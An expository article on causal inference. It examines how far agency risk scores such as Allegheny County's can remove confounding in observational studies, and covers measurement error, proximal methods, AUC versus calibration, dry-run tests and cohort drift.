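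Nguyen and Debray insist on fitting a prognostic score to untreated people alone for this reason. An agency can also fit the score to records from before the treatment existed, or from a population in which it is rare. If no more than 2% of people with any given records receive a treatment that changes their risk by 0.20, then r and m₀ differ by at most 0.004. In *Reducing Bias Amplification in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Wyss, Lunt and colleagues (2014) fitted scores to different populations to compare the painkiller celecoxib with older drugs such as ibuprofen. Before adjustment, the rate of stomach and bowel complications was 21% higher among celecoxib users. It was 3% lower after adjusting for a score fitted to users of the older drugs, and 2% higher after adjusting for a score fitted to people taking neither kind of drug. The margins of error were far wider than the difference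 between these two results, so the choice of population made little practical difference. Neither result matched the findings of clinical trials, probably because insurance claims leave out confounders such as smoking.

The second of these scores required a further assumption because it estimated people's risk when taking no painkiller, while the study compared two painkillers. People with the same risk when taking neither drug may still have different risks on ibuprofen. Wyss and colleagues therefore had to assume that the older drugs had similar effects in both groups.

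### A score for a different outcome

A prognostic score works only for the outcome it predicts. Noroozizadeh and colleagues measured the time to the first of three events, but the county had a separate score for each event.

Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of hospitalization and a 20% chance of jail. The chance of at least one is 20% if the two always happen together, 36% if they are independent, and 40% if they never happen together. Even perfect scores for the separate events therefore only show that the chance of at least one is between 20% and 40%.

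This can produce an apparent effect where there is none. For example, some patients might have crises that always lead to both events, while others have only one event or the other. All of them have a value of 0.20 on both scores. If the second kind make up 60% of the patients without medication and 40% of those with it, then 32% of unmedicated patients and 28% of medicated patients will have an event, even if the medication does nothing. The study's survival models cannot correct for this because they can estimate the average risk among patients with a given set of scores, but not which patients are above or below it.

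Adding scores for other events does no harm in itself. Antonelli and colleagues prove that when the effect is the same for everyone, a researcher who adjusts for a true prognostic score can also adjust for any other function of the covariates and still get the right answer. The proof requires one of the scores, or some combination of them, to be a true prognostic score for the outcome under study. The five county scores would meet that requirement if the events were independent for patients with the same records, because the risk of the first event could then be calculated from the separate risks. Independence seems unlikely, since a single psychiatric crisis can lead to both a police response and a petition for hospitalization.

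Scores for related events can be poor substitutes for each other. Coston and colleagues tested how well their two re-referral models predicted removal from home among families the county had investigated. The model trained on all calls had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the one trained on uninvestigated calls had an AUC of 0.62. The results were this poor even though both outcomes are meant to indicate that a child is in danger and the models had more than 1,000 covariates. The Allegheny schizophrenia scores should do better, because three of them directly predict components of the study's outcome.

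### A score for a different period

The county's scores predict risk over the next 12 months, but the study follows patients for up to 96 months. Two patients with the same one-year risk can have very different risks over eight years.

In a constructed example, one group of patients is in a temporary crisis, with a 20% risk of an event in the first year and 2% in each later year. A second group has a 20% risk every year. Patients in both groups have a correct 12-month score of 0.20. After eight years, 31% of the first group and 83% of the second have had an event. If events are spread evenly within each year, the first group averages about 73 event-free months out of 96, and the second about 45.

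A small imbalance between such patients would be enough to produce estimates like the study's. If the second kind make up 55% of the patients without medication and 45% of those with it, the patients without medication will average nearly three fewer event-free months, even if the medication has no effect. Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate a difference of about 1 to 4 months. Patients in their study who match on all five scores, demographics and earlier adherence probably differ less than these two kinds do. But this kind of confounding can bias the estimate in either direction, so it is a more serious problem than the mixing of treated and untreated risk.

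The mix of events in the study also changes over time. Deaths made up 9% of first events in the year after the first prescription, but about 18% over the whole follow-up, while jail bookings fell from 38% to about 29%. A patient's long-term risk therefore depends more on mortality than their first-year risk does, and a 12-month mortality score may miss illnesses that take several years to kill.

A single probability would be enough for a fixed outcome such as "any of the three events within 12 months". The study's outcome is a time, so its prognostic score has to determine the whole survival curve without treatment. A county could supply this as predicted risks of the combined event at several dates, but five separate probabilities for the same year would not provide the same information.

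### When the score decides who receives the treatment

A risk score does not need to be accurate to remove confounding if the agency uses it to allocate the treatment. Suppose a county has too few places on a programme and holds a lottery, in which people who score 15 or more have an 80% chance of a place and everyone else has a 20% chance. People with the same risk score have the same chance, so the risk score determines the propensity score. By Rosenbaum and Rubin's result, adjusting for the risk score therefore removes all the confounding, even if the scores are random numbers from 1 to 20.

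Narita and Yata (2021) develop this idea for a wide range of algorithms in *Algorithm is Experiment*. They start from the premise that an algorithm's recommendation cannot depend on anything about a person except the recorded inputs. A researcher who knows the algorithm can calculate each person's probability of a recommendation and adjust for it.

Many agencies use a fixed threshold instead of a lottery. Narita and Yata give the example of a system that recommends jail whenever a defendant's score, such as a COMPAS score, exceeds a certain value. Everyone with the same score then gets the same recommendation, so researchers can't compare people with equal scores but different recommendations. Researchers can instead compare people just above the threshold with people just below it, assuming they are otherwise similar. This gives the recommendation's effect near the threshold, which may differ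 from its effect on people with much higher or lower scores.

Narita and Yata's method makes that comparison by slightly varying a person's inputs many times and recording the share of times the algorithm recommends the treatment. Someone far from the threshold gets 0 or 1 and drops out of the analysis, while someone close to it gets a value in between. This requires both the inputs and the algorithm. With only the score, a researcher can still compare people on either side of the threshold, but this works poorly if the score takes just a few values, because people in neighbouring groups may not be very similar.

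Narita and Yata tested the method on federal relief for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. A hospital qualified if it had a large enough share of low-income patients, at least $25,000 of unpaid care per bed, and a profit margin of 3% or less. A simple regression suggested that every extra $1 million allowed a hospital to care for 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. Controlling for the three measures in the ordinary way still gave a significant increase. When they compared hospitals close to the eligibility cut-offs, the estimates ranged from about one to four fewer patients and were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The eligible and ineligible hospitals in this comparison had similar finances and patient numbers, which makes the result more credible.

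In most public agencies, an official can overrule the algorithm, so the score accounts for who received the recommendation but not for who received the treatment. Narita and Yata therefore divide the recommendation's effect on the outcome by its effect on the share of people treated. For example, if a recommendation raises the share of defendants in jail from 20% to 70% and lowers the rearrest rate by 5 percentage points, then jail lowers the rearrest rate by 5 / 0.5 = 10 points among defendants whose detention depended on the recommendation. This is valid only if the recommendation affects rearrest solely through detention.

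Overruling can be very common. Imai and colleagues ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in four Utah counties. This bail tool scores defendants on nine facts, mostly about their criminal history. Judges saw its recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random. When judges saw a recommendation to release, they still required cash bail about 72% of the time. They also had the arresting officer's account of what happened, which the tool does not use. A researcher studying the effect of cash bail could not adjust for the score alone, so Imai and colleagues also adjusted for the text of the officers' statements.

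Nothing in the schizophrenia paper suggests that Allegheny County's risk scores determined who refilled a prescription. The scores can therefore remove the confounding only to the extent that they capture patients' risk or their chance of missing medication.

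## What remains when the score measures the confounders imperfectly

Even a score built for the right outcome contains errors. The agency estimates the score's weights from a limited number of past cases, drops some fields and works from files with gaps. Adjusting for such a score usually removes only some of the confounding. How much remains depends largely on the score's reliability, which is the share of its variance that comes from the thing measured rather than from error.

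### How much bias is left

Suppose there is one confounder, such as how ill a patient is, and every relationship is a straight line. Let U be the illness, A the treatment, S the score and Y the outcome, with U, A and S scaled to have a variance of 1:

A = cU + noise

S = √L · U + error

Y = τA + bU + noise

Here c is the correlation between treatment and illness, L is the reliability of the score, τ is the effect of the treatment and b is the effect of illness on the outcome. A researcher who ignores illness estimates τ + bc, so the bias is bc.

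To adjust for the score, a regression takes out the part of the treatment that the score predicts and uses only the rest. The correlation between A and S is c√L, so the rest is

R = A − c√L · S.

The variance of R is 1 − Lc². Its covariance with illness is c − c√L · √L = c(1 − L), which is zero only if the score is perfect. The bias after adjustment is b times this covariance, divided by the variance of R. Dividing that by the original bias, bc, gives

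share of the bias left = (1 − L) / (1 − Lc²).

With a reliability of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.4 / 0.85, or 47%. This is higher than 40%, the part of the score's variance that is error, because adjusting for the score also removes some of the variation in treatment, so the remaining confounding is larger relative to the variation that is left. The table shows the share for other values.

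| Reliability of the score | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 61% | 67% | 81% |
| 0.6 | 41% | 47% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 25% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 13% | 24% |

A score therefore helps least when the treated and untreated differ most, which is when a researcher needs it most.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates*, derive a version for several confounders, which reduces to this formula when there is only one. With several, the bias depends on both reliability and how strongly each confounder affects the treatment and the outcome. The biases from different confounders can add up or partly cancel.

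### Why more patients do not help

The formula for the bias does not include the number of patients, so a larger study reduces random error but not bias. Its confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

In a constructed example, adjustment leaves a bias of one month. With 1,500 patients, the standard error is also one month, and a 95% confidence interval contains the true effect 83% of the time. With 6,000 patients, the standard error is half a month, and the interval contains the true effect 48% of the time. With 24,000 patients, the interval contains it 2% of the time.

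Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days and measured heat by people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, instead of by thermometer. The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49 before adjustment, 0.33 after adjusting for the ratings and −0.02 after adjusting for the actual temperature. In 92% of 10,000 repeated simulations, the association was still statistically significant after adjusting for the ratings.

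They also calculated how often a study would find an association where none exists, which should happen 5% of the time. With 3,000 people, correlations of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.8, it happens 16% of the time. With 30,000 people, correlations of only 0.2 and the same reliability, it happens 25% of the time. At a reliability of 0.4, these rates rise to 48% and 76%.

In their results, false findings were most common at moderate reliability. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, trace this pattern to an assumption that the treatment and the confounder are measured equally badly. Under that assumption, a useless measure of the confounder comes with a useless measure of the treatment, which is not associated with anything. When Zoh and colleagues let the two reliabilities differ, the false association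 shrank steadily as the measure of the confounder improved. The formula above behaves the same way, so in this simple setting a poor score is better than none.

### When adjusting for a score can add bias

Outside the linear case, a poor score is not always better than none. Epidemiologists long assumed that adjusting for an imperfect measure of a yes-or-no confounder gives an estimate between the unadjusted one and the truth. In *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, Ogburn and VanderWeele (2012) proved this when the confounder affects the outcome in the same direction among treated and untreated people, and gave a counterexample when the directions differ. They also proved the result for the effect on the treated.

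The following year Ogburn and Vanderweele (2013), in *Bias attenuation results for nondifferentially mismeasured ordinal and coarsened confounders*, extended the result to confounders with several ordered levels, such as mild, moderate and severe illness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Indirectly Measured Confounding Using Large-Scale Propensity Score*, extended it further, to studies that also adjust for other covariates. In their version, adjustment is sure not to increase the bias if four conditions hold:

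- Among people with the same true level of the confounder, errors in the proxy have nothing to do with treatment or outcome.
- As the confounder rises, the chance of treatment moves in only one direction.
- As the confounder rises, the average outcome also moves in only one direction, among both treated and untreated people.
- Large errors in the proxy are no more likely than small ones.

A constructed example shows what can happen when the third condition fails. A drug lowers the risk of hospitalization from 60% to 20% for severely ill patients and raises it from 20% to 60% for mildly ill ones. Half the patients are severely ill, so the average treatment effect is zero. Doctors give the drug to 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of mildly ill ones. As a result, 28% of both treated and untreated patients go to hospital, and the unadjusted comparison happens to give the correct estimate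 of zero. If a researcher adjusts for a flag that marks 90% of severely ill patients and 40% of mildly ill ones, the drug appears to raise the risk by 1.1 percentage points.

The error here is small. *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (2021) identifies conditions under which a proxy still helps when the confounder's effect changes direction.

Adjusting for a score can produce much larger errors when the score captures one confounder but misses another that biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose that worsening illness makes unmedicated patients appear to lose four event-free months. Some other patients stop taking medication because they feel well, which makes the unmedicated appear to gain three. The unadjusted estimate is then wrong by only one month. Adjusting for a score that captures worsening illness perfectly but misses how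 well patients feel removes only the first bias, so the estimate is wrong by three months in the other direction. The first condition fails in this example because what the score misses affects the treatment. *On the bias of adjusting for a non-differentially mismeasured discrete confounder* warns that errors of this kind can have unpredictable results, especially when their pattern is unknown.

The same condition is doubtful in Allegheny County. Patients who fill their prescriptions are in contact with services that keep records, so the county may know more about their illnesses than about those of patients who have lost contact. The second condition could also fail if the most severely ill patients miss fewer doses than moderately ill ones because they live in supervised housing or receive long-acting injections. Adjusting for the scores probably reduced the bias in the schizophrenia study,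 since worsening illness is an obvious confounder and the scores should partly reflect it, but the theorems do not guarantee this.

Rich records can make up for a confounder that nobody measured directly. Zhang and colleagues simulated 5,000 patients with 100 measured covariates and one unmeasured confounder. When the covariates almost completely determined the confounder, adjusting for them worked about as well as measuring it. As the researchers added noise to the relationship, the estimate moved towards what they would have found by ignoring the confounder.

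They then compared two blood pressure drugs using real health records, with and without information on diabetes. When experts chose the covariates, leaving out diabetes changed the hazard ratio for chronic kidney disease from 0.86 to 0.77. With more than 60,000 covariates, the ratio changed from 0.89 to 0.84. Other diagnoses and prescriptions apparently supplied some of the missing information. A researcher with five risk scores has far fewer variables that could do this.

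### Corrections and what they require

A researcher who knows how large a score's errors are can correct for them. Several recent methods either estimate the size of the errors or don't require knowing it, but most need information that an agency would have to supply.

Song and Hong's method is for studies that measure a hidden trait, such as confidence in mathematics, with several questions. Researchers usually combine the answers into one score and treat it as exact. They can also use the answers to estimate how large the errors are, because answers to questions about the same trait should agree. The method subtracts the estimated error variance from the variance of the score before calculating the effect. It does this within double machine learning, which uses flexible models to remove what the other covariates predict about the treatment and the outcome.

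The two researchers simulated 12 combinations of sample size, measurement quality and strength of confounding, 1,000 times each. With a true effect of 0.30, the uncorrected estimates were too high by 0.03 to 0.12, and they were no better with 5,000 people than with 500. The correction removed 66% to 95% of this bias. But when the measurement errors were strongly related to the treatment, the corrected estimates were worse than the uncorrected ones, which is a serious limitation for administrative records. Reliability can also differ between groups, and then a single correction will not suit every group.

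In *Measurement Induced Confounding*, Perrett and Kanopka (2026) simulated 1,000 people whose motivation affected both whether they went to college and how much they earned, and measured motivation with 100 questions. Even with that many questions, adjusting for the total score in a regression left a bias of 0.05 standard deviations of income, more than a third of the true effect of college. Weighting people by their propensity scores left a bias of 0.10 to 0.13, nearly as large as the true effect. The confidence intervals contained the true effect less often than they should have.

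Perrett and Kanopka also examined the problem using real data from a randomised trial of mathematics training. Participants had said whether they would prefer mathematics or vocabulary training before being randomly assigned to one. Keeping only those who got their preference produces a dataset in which people have, in effect, chosen their own treatment. In the randomised trial, the estimated effect of mathematics training on a later test was 0.76 points. Regressions on the self-selected group gave 1.19 to 1.24, even after adjusting for a 12-question pretest and other covariates. Perrett and Kanopka's own method gave 0.73. It jointly models how ability affects the pretest answers, the choice of training and the final result, while treating each person's ability as uncertain. One dataset is limited evidence, and the method assumes that these relationships have a simple mathematical form.

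Adjusting for every answer separately did not remove all the confounding in the simulations either. The same would be true of agency records if the confounder is a patient's actual condition. Bookings, diagnoses and claims are then like answers to a questionnaire, and even a researcher who had all of them would have some confounding left. Perrett and Kanopka's method could help that researcher, but it requires the individual records, so it can't be used by someone who has only the county's scores.

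In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) present a method for regressions that use machine learning predictions, such as a language model's rating of a speech's tone, without a validation sample of known true values. They randomly divide the data into two halves, match each speech in the first half to the most similar speech in the second, and use the second speech's rating as an instrument for the first's. The regression then relies only on what the two ratings have in common, which comes from the speeches themselves if the errors in the two ratings are independent.

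In the simulations with the least noise, the typical error of the uncorrected estimate was about 0.17 with either 5,000 or 50,000 documents. The correction raised the error to 0.25 with 5,000 documents, the smallest sample, but lowered it to 0.09 with 50,000. The correction also barely helped when all the ratings shared an error. At the highest noise level, with a true coefficient of −2, the typical error was 1.43 with the correction and 1.50 without it.

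Allegheny County's scores do not meet the method's requirements. A researcher needs the underlying records to find similar patients. Even with the records, the errors would not be independent, because a logistic regression gives two patients with identical records the same score, so a wrong weight shifts both scores by the same amount.

A different problem arises when officials act on a noisy measure. US states must identify schools where particular groups of students consistently do badly, but the average for a group of six students depends heavily on how they felt on the day of the test. In *Propensity score adjustment when errors in achievement measures inform treatment assignment*, Wasserman, Hansen and Elliott (2026) present two new methods that compare schools by their estimated true averages rather than their recorded ones. In simulations with small groups of students, matching on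 recorded averages left 21% of treated schools without a match, while the new methods left 5% and 2%. They also reduced the typical error for small groups from 51 points to about 35.

The new methods improved precision, but one of them had a bias of 13 points. Matching on the recorded averages had a bias of only 0.4 points for small groups, as expected when the recorded scores, errors included, determine who is treated. A typical error of 35 points is still far too large for the estimates to be useful when the true effect is 5.5 points. The methods also depend on the standard errors that state education agencies publish for their tests, and Allegheny County would have to supply something similar for its risk scores.

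Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities, which requires nothing from the agency. The formula for remaining bias gives a rough version of this for the schizophrenia study. The gap between patients with and without medication was 7.91 months before adjustment, and the causal survival forest's estimate at the 3-month snapshot was 3.05 months, or 39% of that. If going without medication had no effect, the whole gap would be bias, and 39% of it would remain after adjustment. With a correlation of 0.5 between treatment and confounder, a reliability of 0.68 would produce this result. The implied effect of going without medication is a loss of 1.4 months at a reliability of 0.8 and 2.3 months at 0.9.

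The calculation treats the five scores, demographics and earlier adherence as a single proxy, and the unadjusted gap is only roughly comparable with the adjusted estimate. The correlation of 0.5 is also a guess, although a correlation of 0.2 gives a similar break-even reliability of 0.62. The study's other main estimates at 3 months run from 1.2 to 4.4 months, and their break-even reliabilities run from 0.88 down to 0.52. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not report the scores' reliability, so readers cannot tell whether it is above or below these values.

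### Using two kinds of proxy to recover the effect

Proximal causal inference can in principle remove all the confounding using imperfect proxies of unknown reliability, but it needs two kinds. A treatment-side proxy, Z, may be related to the treatment but is related to the outcome only through the confounder and the treatment. An outcome-side proxy, W, may be related to the outcome but is related to the treatment and to Z only through the confounder. In a study of medication, Z might be the number of clinic appointments a patient missed earlier, and W a doctor's rating of symptoms at the start.

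In the linear case, the outcome-side proxy is W = wU + error. Among patients with the same treatment A and the same Z, the average outcome and the average of W are

E[Y | A, Z] = τA + b · E[U | A, Z]

E[W | A, Z] = w · E[U | A, Z].

Both contain the average illness, E[U | A, Z], which nobody can observe. Replacing it in the first equation using the second gives

E[Y | A, Z] = τA + (b/w) · E[W | A, Z].

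The researcher can estimate everything here except τ and b/w from the data. They first predict W from A and Z, then regress the outcome on the treatment and this prediction. The coefficient on the treatment is the effect τ. Errors in W don't bias it because they average out among patients with the same A and Z.

Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers must know what the unmeasured confounder is, understand the causes well enough to choose suitable proxies, and be sure that no other confounder remains. The proxies must also carry enough information. In the linear case, a study with three separate unmeasured confounders needs at least three proxies of each kind. Allegheny County's five scores, divided into two groups, could therefore handle at most two such confounders.

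A more basic obstacle is that the scores come from the same files. Suppose a researcher used the shelter score as Z and the hospitalization score as W. If the county is missing a patient's insurance claims, both scores will probably be too low. The scores are then related through their shared error as well as through the patient's illness, and the researcher cannot separate these two sources.

The linear model shows how much damage this does. If both scores have reliability L, and r is the correlation between their errors, then the share of the original bias left by the proximal method is

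r(1 − L) / [L + r(1 − L) − Lc²].

The table gives constructed results for a reliability of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5 between treatment and confounder, and includes the results of adjusting for both scores.

| Correlation between the scores' errors | Bias left after adjusting for both scores | Bias left by the proximal method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 31% |
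| 0.75 | 44% | 40% |
| 1 | 47% | 47% |

The proximal method removes all the bias when the errors are independent, but does no better than adjusting for a single score when they are identical. Shared errors also make ordinary adjustment less effective, as the middle column shows, and *Propensity score-based estimators with multiple error-prone covariates* reports the same pattern in simulations with propensity scores.

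Nobody outside the county can calculate the correlation between the scores' errors without a measure of the patients' true condition. The correlation is unlikely to be near zero, because the scores share records and gaps in coverage. It would be better to pair a county score with a measure from outside the county's files, such as a patient survey or a clinician's rating, which a missing insurance claim would not affect.

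## What a check of predictive accuracy can and cannot show

A risk score that predicts outcomes accurately can still leave all the confounding in place, while a much less accurate score can remove it. Researchers nevertheless often treat accurate prediction as evidence that a score will control confounding, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues did with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.88. They do so because anyone who has the outcomes can check how well a score predicts them, whereas nobody outside the agency can easily measure how reliable the score is.

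### How to calculate AUC and calibration

An AUC is based on every possible pair of one person who had the event and one who did not. It is the share of pairs in which the person with the event has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two people with the event have scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and three people without it have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.7 is higher than all three scores, which adds 3 to the count. The 0.3 is lower than one, equal to one and higher than one, which adds 1.5. The AUC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75.

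The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Calibration depends on the predicted values themselves. Researchers can check it by grouping people by predicted risk and comparing each group's average prediction with the share who had the event. If the predictions are well calibrated, about 20 of 200 people with predictions close to 10% should have the event. Calibration can be summarized by the slope of a line that relates observed to predicted risk. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0.5 means that observed risk rises only half as fast as predicted risk. Researchers can also use the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which gives a small p-value when the gaps between predicted and observed risk are larger than chance would explain.

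A score can be well calibrated and have a low AUC, or the reverse. If an agency gave everyone the average risk, its predictions would be perfectly calibrated but would have an AUC of 0.5. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review risk assessment in criminal courts. They report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools and note that very few validation studies report calibration.

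Poor calibration is a bigger problem for a judge than for a researcher. A judge may detain someone because a prediction is twice as high as it should be, but doubling every score would not affect a researcher's adjustment. The researcher needs to know which characteristics the score reflects, and neither measure shows that.

### Accurate scores that leave confounding in place

In a constructed example, 1,000 patients differ in two ways. Half have a long arrest record (V = 1) and half are in a crisis (C = 1), and the two are unrelated. Both raise the risk of jail within a year, but only a crisis makes patients more likely to miss their medication:

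risk of jail = 0.05 + 0.5V + 0.2C

chance of missing medication = 0.2 + 0.6C.

Missing medication has no effect on the risk of jail. Even so, 46% of the patients without medication go to jail, compared with 34% of those with it, because patients without medication are more often in a crisis (80% versus 20%). Confounding accounts for the entire difference of 12 percentage points.

A score built only from the arrest record gives patients a risk of 0.65 if they have one and 0.15 if they do not. Of the 400 patients who go to jail, 325 have an arrest record, compared with 175 of the 600 who do not go. There are 400 × 600 = 240,000 pairs. The patient who goes to jail has the higher score in 138,125 of them, and the scores tie in 88,750, so

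AUC = (138,125 + ½ × 88,750) / 240,000 = 0.76.

Adjusting for this score does not help. Among patients with an arrest record, 71% of those without medication and 59% of those with it go to jail. Among patients without an arrest record, the figures are 21% and 9%. The gap is 12 percentage points in both groups.

A score based only on whether a patient is in a crisis has an AUC of 0.60, which most agencies would consider poor. Yet adjusting for it removes the whole gap in jail rates between patients with and without medication, because in both groups 50% of patients in a crisis and 30% of the others go to jail.

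| Characteristics in the score | AUC | False difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest record | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Crisis | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0 |

All three scores are perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check would not help the researcher choose between them. Checking calibration separately for patients with and without medication would show a mismatch, because the first score predicts 15% for all patients without an arrest record, while the observed rates in the two medication groups are 21% and 9%. But a harmful treatment could produce the same mismatch. To interpret it, the researcher would already need to know whether missing medication causes harm, which is what the study is meant to determine.

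The example is relevant to the jail score, the strongest in the schizophrenia study, with an AUC of 0.88. If that score relies on criminal records as heavily as the county's newer jail model does, much of its accuracy may come from criminal history. That part of its accuracy removes confounding only to the extent that criminal history is related to missed refills. The two are probably related to some degree, but the AUC does not measure how closely.

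A check of accuracy can still show that a score is useless. If a score barely predicts the outcome in the study's own population, adjusting for it is unlikely to remove much confounding.

### Testing a score on people who were never treated

A better test applies the score to a comparison in which the right answer is known. Hansen, who developed the theory of prognostic scores, proposed such a test in 2006, and Wyss, Hansen and colleagues (2017), in *The “Dry-Run” Analysis*, evaluated it. It works as follows:

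1. Estimate everyone's propensity score.
2. Set aside the people who received the treatment.
3. Randomly label some of the untreated people "pseudo-treated", favouring those with high propensity scores.
4. Adjust for the risk score and compare the outcomes of the pseudo-treated with those of the other untreated people.
5. Repeat with new random labels and average the results.

Nobody in this comparison received the treatment, so its true effect is zero. Any difference that remains after adjustment is "pseudo-bias", an estimate of the bias that the score would leave in the real study. To make the two groups differ in the way that treated and untreated people do, the researcher sets each person's odds of the label in proportion to their odds of treatment:

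πᵢ / (1 − πᵢ) = k · eᵢ / (1 − eᵢ),

where πᵢ is the chance of the label, eᵢ is the propensity score, and k makes the pseudo-treated as large a share of the untreated as the treated are of the whole study.

In the constructed example, the untreated are the 500 patients with medication, 100 of whom are in a crisis. The formula gives those 100 patients a 91% chance of the label and the others a 40% chance. Adjusting for the arrest-record score leaves a pseudo-bias of about 0.07, while adjusting for the crisis score leaves none. The dry run therefore correctly favors the crisis score, even though the arrest-record score has the higher AUC. The pseudo-bias is smaller than the actual bias of 0.12 because so few patients with medication are in a crisis.

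Wyss and colleagues simulated 100 scenarios, each with different links between ten covariates, the treatment and the outcome. In every scenario they fitted 32 risk models and compared each model's remaining bias with its pseudo-bias, AUC and Hosmer-Lemeshow p-value. Pseudo-bias was the best guide to the actual bias when the propensity model was right or nearly right, but the AUC was better when that model was badly wrong.

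The AUC worked fairly well for ranking models fitted to the same data. Across all the scenarios, however, it had little correlation with bias, so a reader can tell little from a single figure such as 0.75 about how much confounding a score will remove. The ranking result is also limited, because all 32 models contained all ten covariates and differed only in whether they included squares and interactions. None left out a confounder altogether, as the arrest-record score does and an agency's score easily could.

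The researchers then applied the test to 67,667 Medicare patients who had started one of two blood thinners, dabigatran or warfarin. The dabigatran patients were already healthier when they started. A risk score for stroke or death, fitted to earlier warfarin patients, had an AUC of 0.78 but failed the Hosmer-Lemeshow calibration test. In the dry run, every patient was on warfarin, yet before adjustment the pseudo-treated appeared to have a 43% lower rate of stroke or death. After matching on the score, the difference was about 2%, well within the margin of error. A researcher who relied on the calibration test might have discarded a score that worked. In the real comparison, the hazard ratio was 0.48 before adjustment, 0.87 after matching on the risk score, and 0.88 after matching on the propensity score.

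A large drawback of the dry run for users of agency scores is that they need the covariates to estimate the propensity score. Wyss and colleagues also emphasise that the test provides no information about confounders that nobody measured. Noroozizadeh and colleagues could have run it with demographics and earlier adherence, but not with the county's records. The county could run it on patients who filled their prescriptions and publish only the pseudo-bias.

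The AUC of a propensity model is an even poorer guide. It measures how well the covariates predict who receives the treatment, and in a perfectly randomised trial the correct value is 0.5. Adding the distance to a patient's pharmacy might raise the AUC considerably, but if distance affects refills and not jail, including it removes no confounding and makes the estimate less precise. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* therefore advises researchers to choose covariates that affect the outcome rather than aim for the best prediction of treatment. The AUC becomes useful after matching, when a value close to 0.5 means that the covariates no longer distinguish treated from untreated people. *Propensity score to detect baseline imbalance in cluster randomized trials* reports that Franklin and colleagues found the AUC after matching predicted bias well in large enough samples.

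### Choosing the people and the period for a check

Testing a risk score on the same people whose records were used to set its weights overstates its accuracy, because the weights partly reflect chance patterns in those records. Wyss and colleagues warn that a score fitted too closely to a study's untreated people can also bias the estimated treatment effect. Fitting the score to other people avoids this bias.

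The check should also use the study's own population, as the check of the schizophrenia scores did. In the constructed example, the arrest-record score has an AUC of 0.76 among all patients but only 0.5 among those with an arrest record, who all have the same score. Published AUCs also vary from place to place. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite values from 0.42 to 0.82 for nine tools used in sentencing. The range narrows to 0.57–0.75 in studies of more than 500 people, so some of the spread is probably noise.

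Scores can also become less accurate over time. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023), Montana, Nagin and colleagues followed 1,057 people from Chicago. They fitted models to people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s, who grew up when arrests were much less common. The table shows the results for two of the models, one with a handful of well-known risk factors and one that could use 35 characteristics.

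| | Older cohort | Younger cohort |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, few risk factors | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| AUC, 35 characteristics | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Calibration slope, few risk factors | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Calibration slope, 35 characteristics | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The larger model's AUC barely fell, yet it overpredicted arrests in the younger cohort by 56%, and the smaller model did so by 89%. Recalibration would not fully solve the problem, because both the overall arrest rate and the relationships between the risk factors and arrest had changed. When Montana and colleagues fitted new models to the younger cohort, on average only 53% of the people in the old models' riskiest quarter were also in the new models' riskiest quarter, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

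Part of this reshuffling may be noise, because the cohorts were small. Montana and colleagues argue otherwise because different methods agreed much better within the older cohort, with overlaps of 65% to 98%. But those methods all used the same people, so they shared the same chance patterns. The evidence of overprediction is more convincing, since it appeared with every method and in every racial group examined.

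If every prediction is too high by the same proportion, a researcher who studies a single year can adjust for the score as usual. Pooling several years is riskier because that proportion may change. Suppose that a score of 0.30 means a 30% risk in early years and a 19% risk in later ones, and that two thirds of the treated people but only one third of the untreated come from the early years. Among people with that score, the treated will have an event rate nearly 4 percentage points higher than the untreated even if the treatment does nothing. Also adjusting for the calendar year would remove this error, but not one caused by a change in who ranks highest.

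### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

Courts can observe whether defendants miss a hearing only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In a hypothetical case, a judge sees 100 defendants with identical records, releases 60 and detains 40 who seem unreliable in court. Twelve of the 60, or 20%, miss their hearing. If half of the detained defendants would also have missed theirs, the true risk for the whole group is 32%. A model fitted to released defendants will predict 20%, and that prediction will appear perfectly calibrated when checked against other released defendants.

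More data of the same kind cannot correct the error, because the judge acted on something that is not in the records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one remedy, which uses courts that assign cases to judges at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would detain, so researchers can observe how those defendants behave. But even the most lenient judge detains some defendants, and researchers still have to make assumptions about them.

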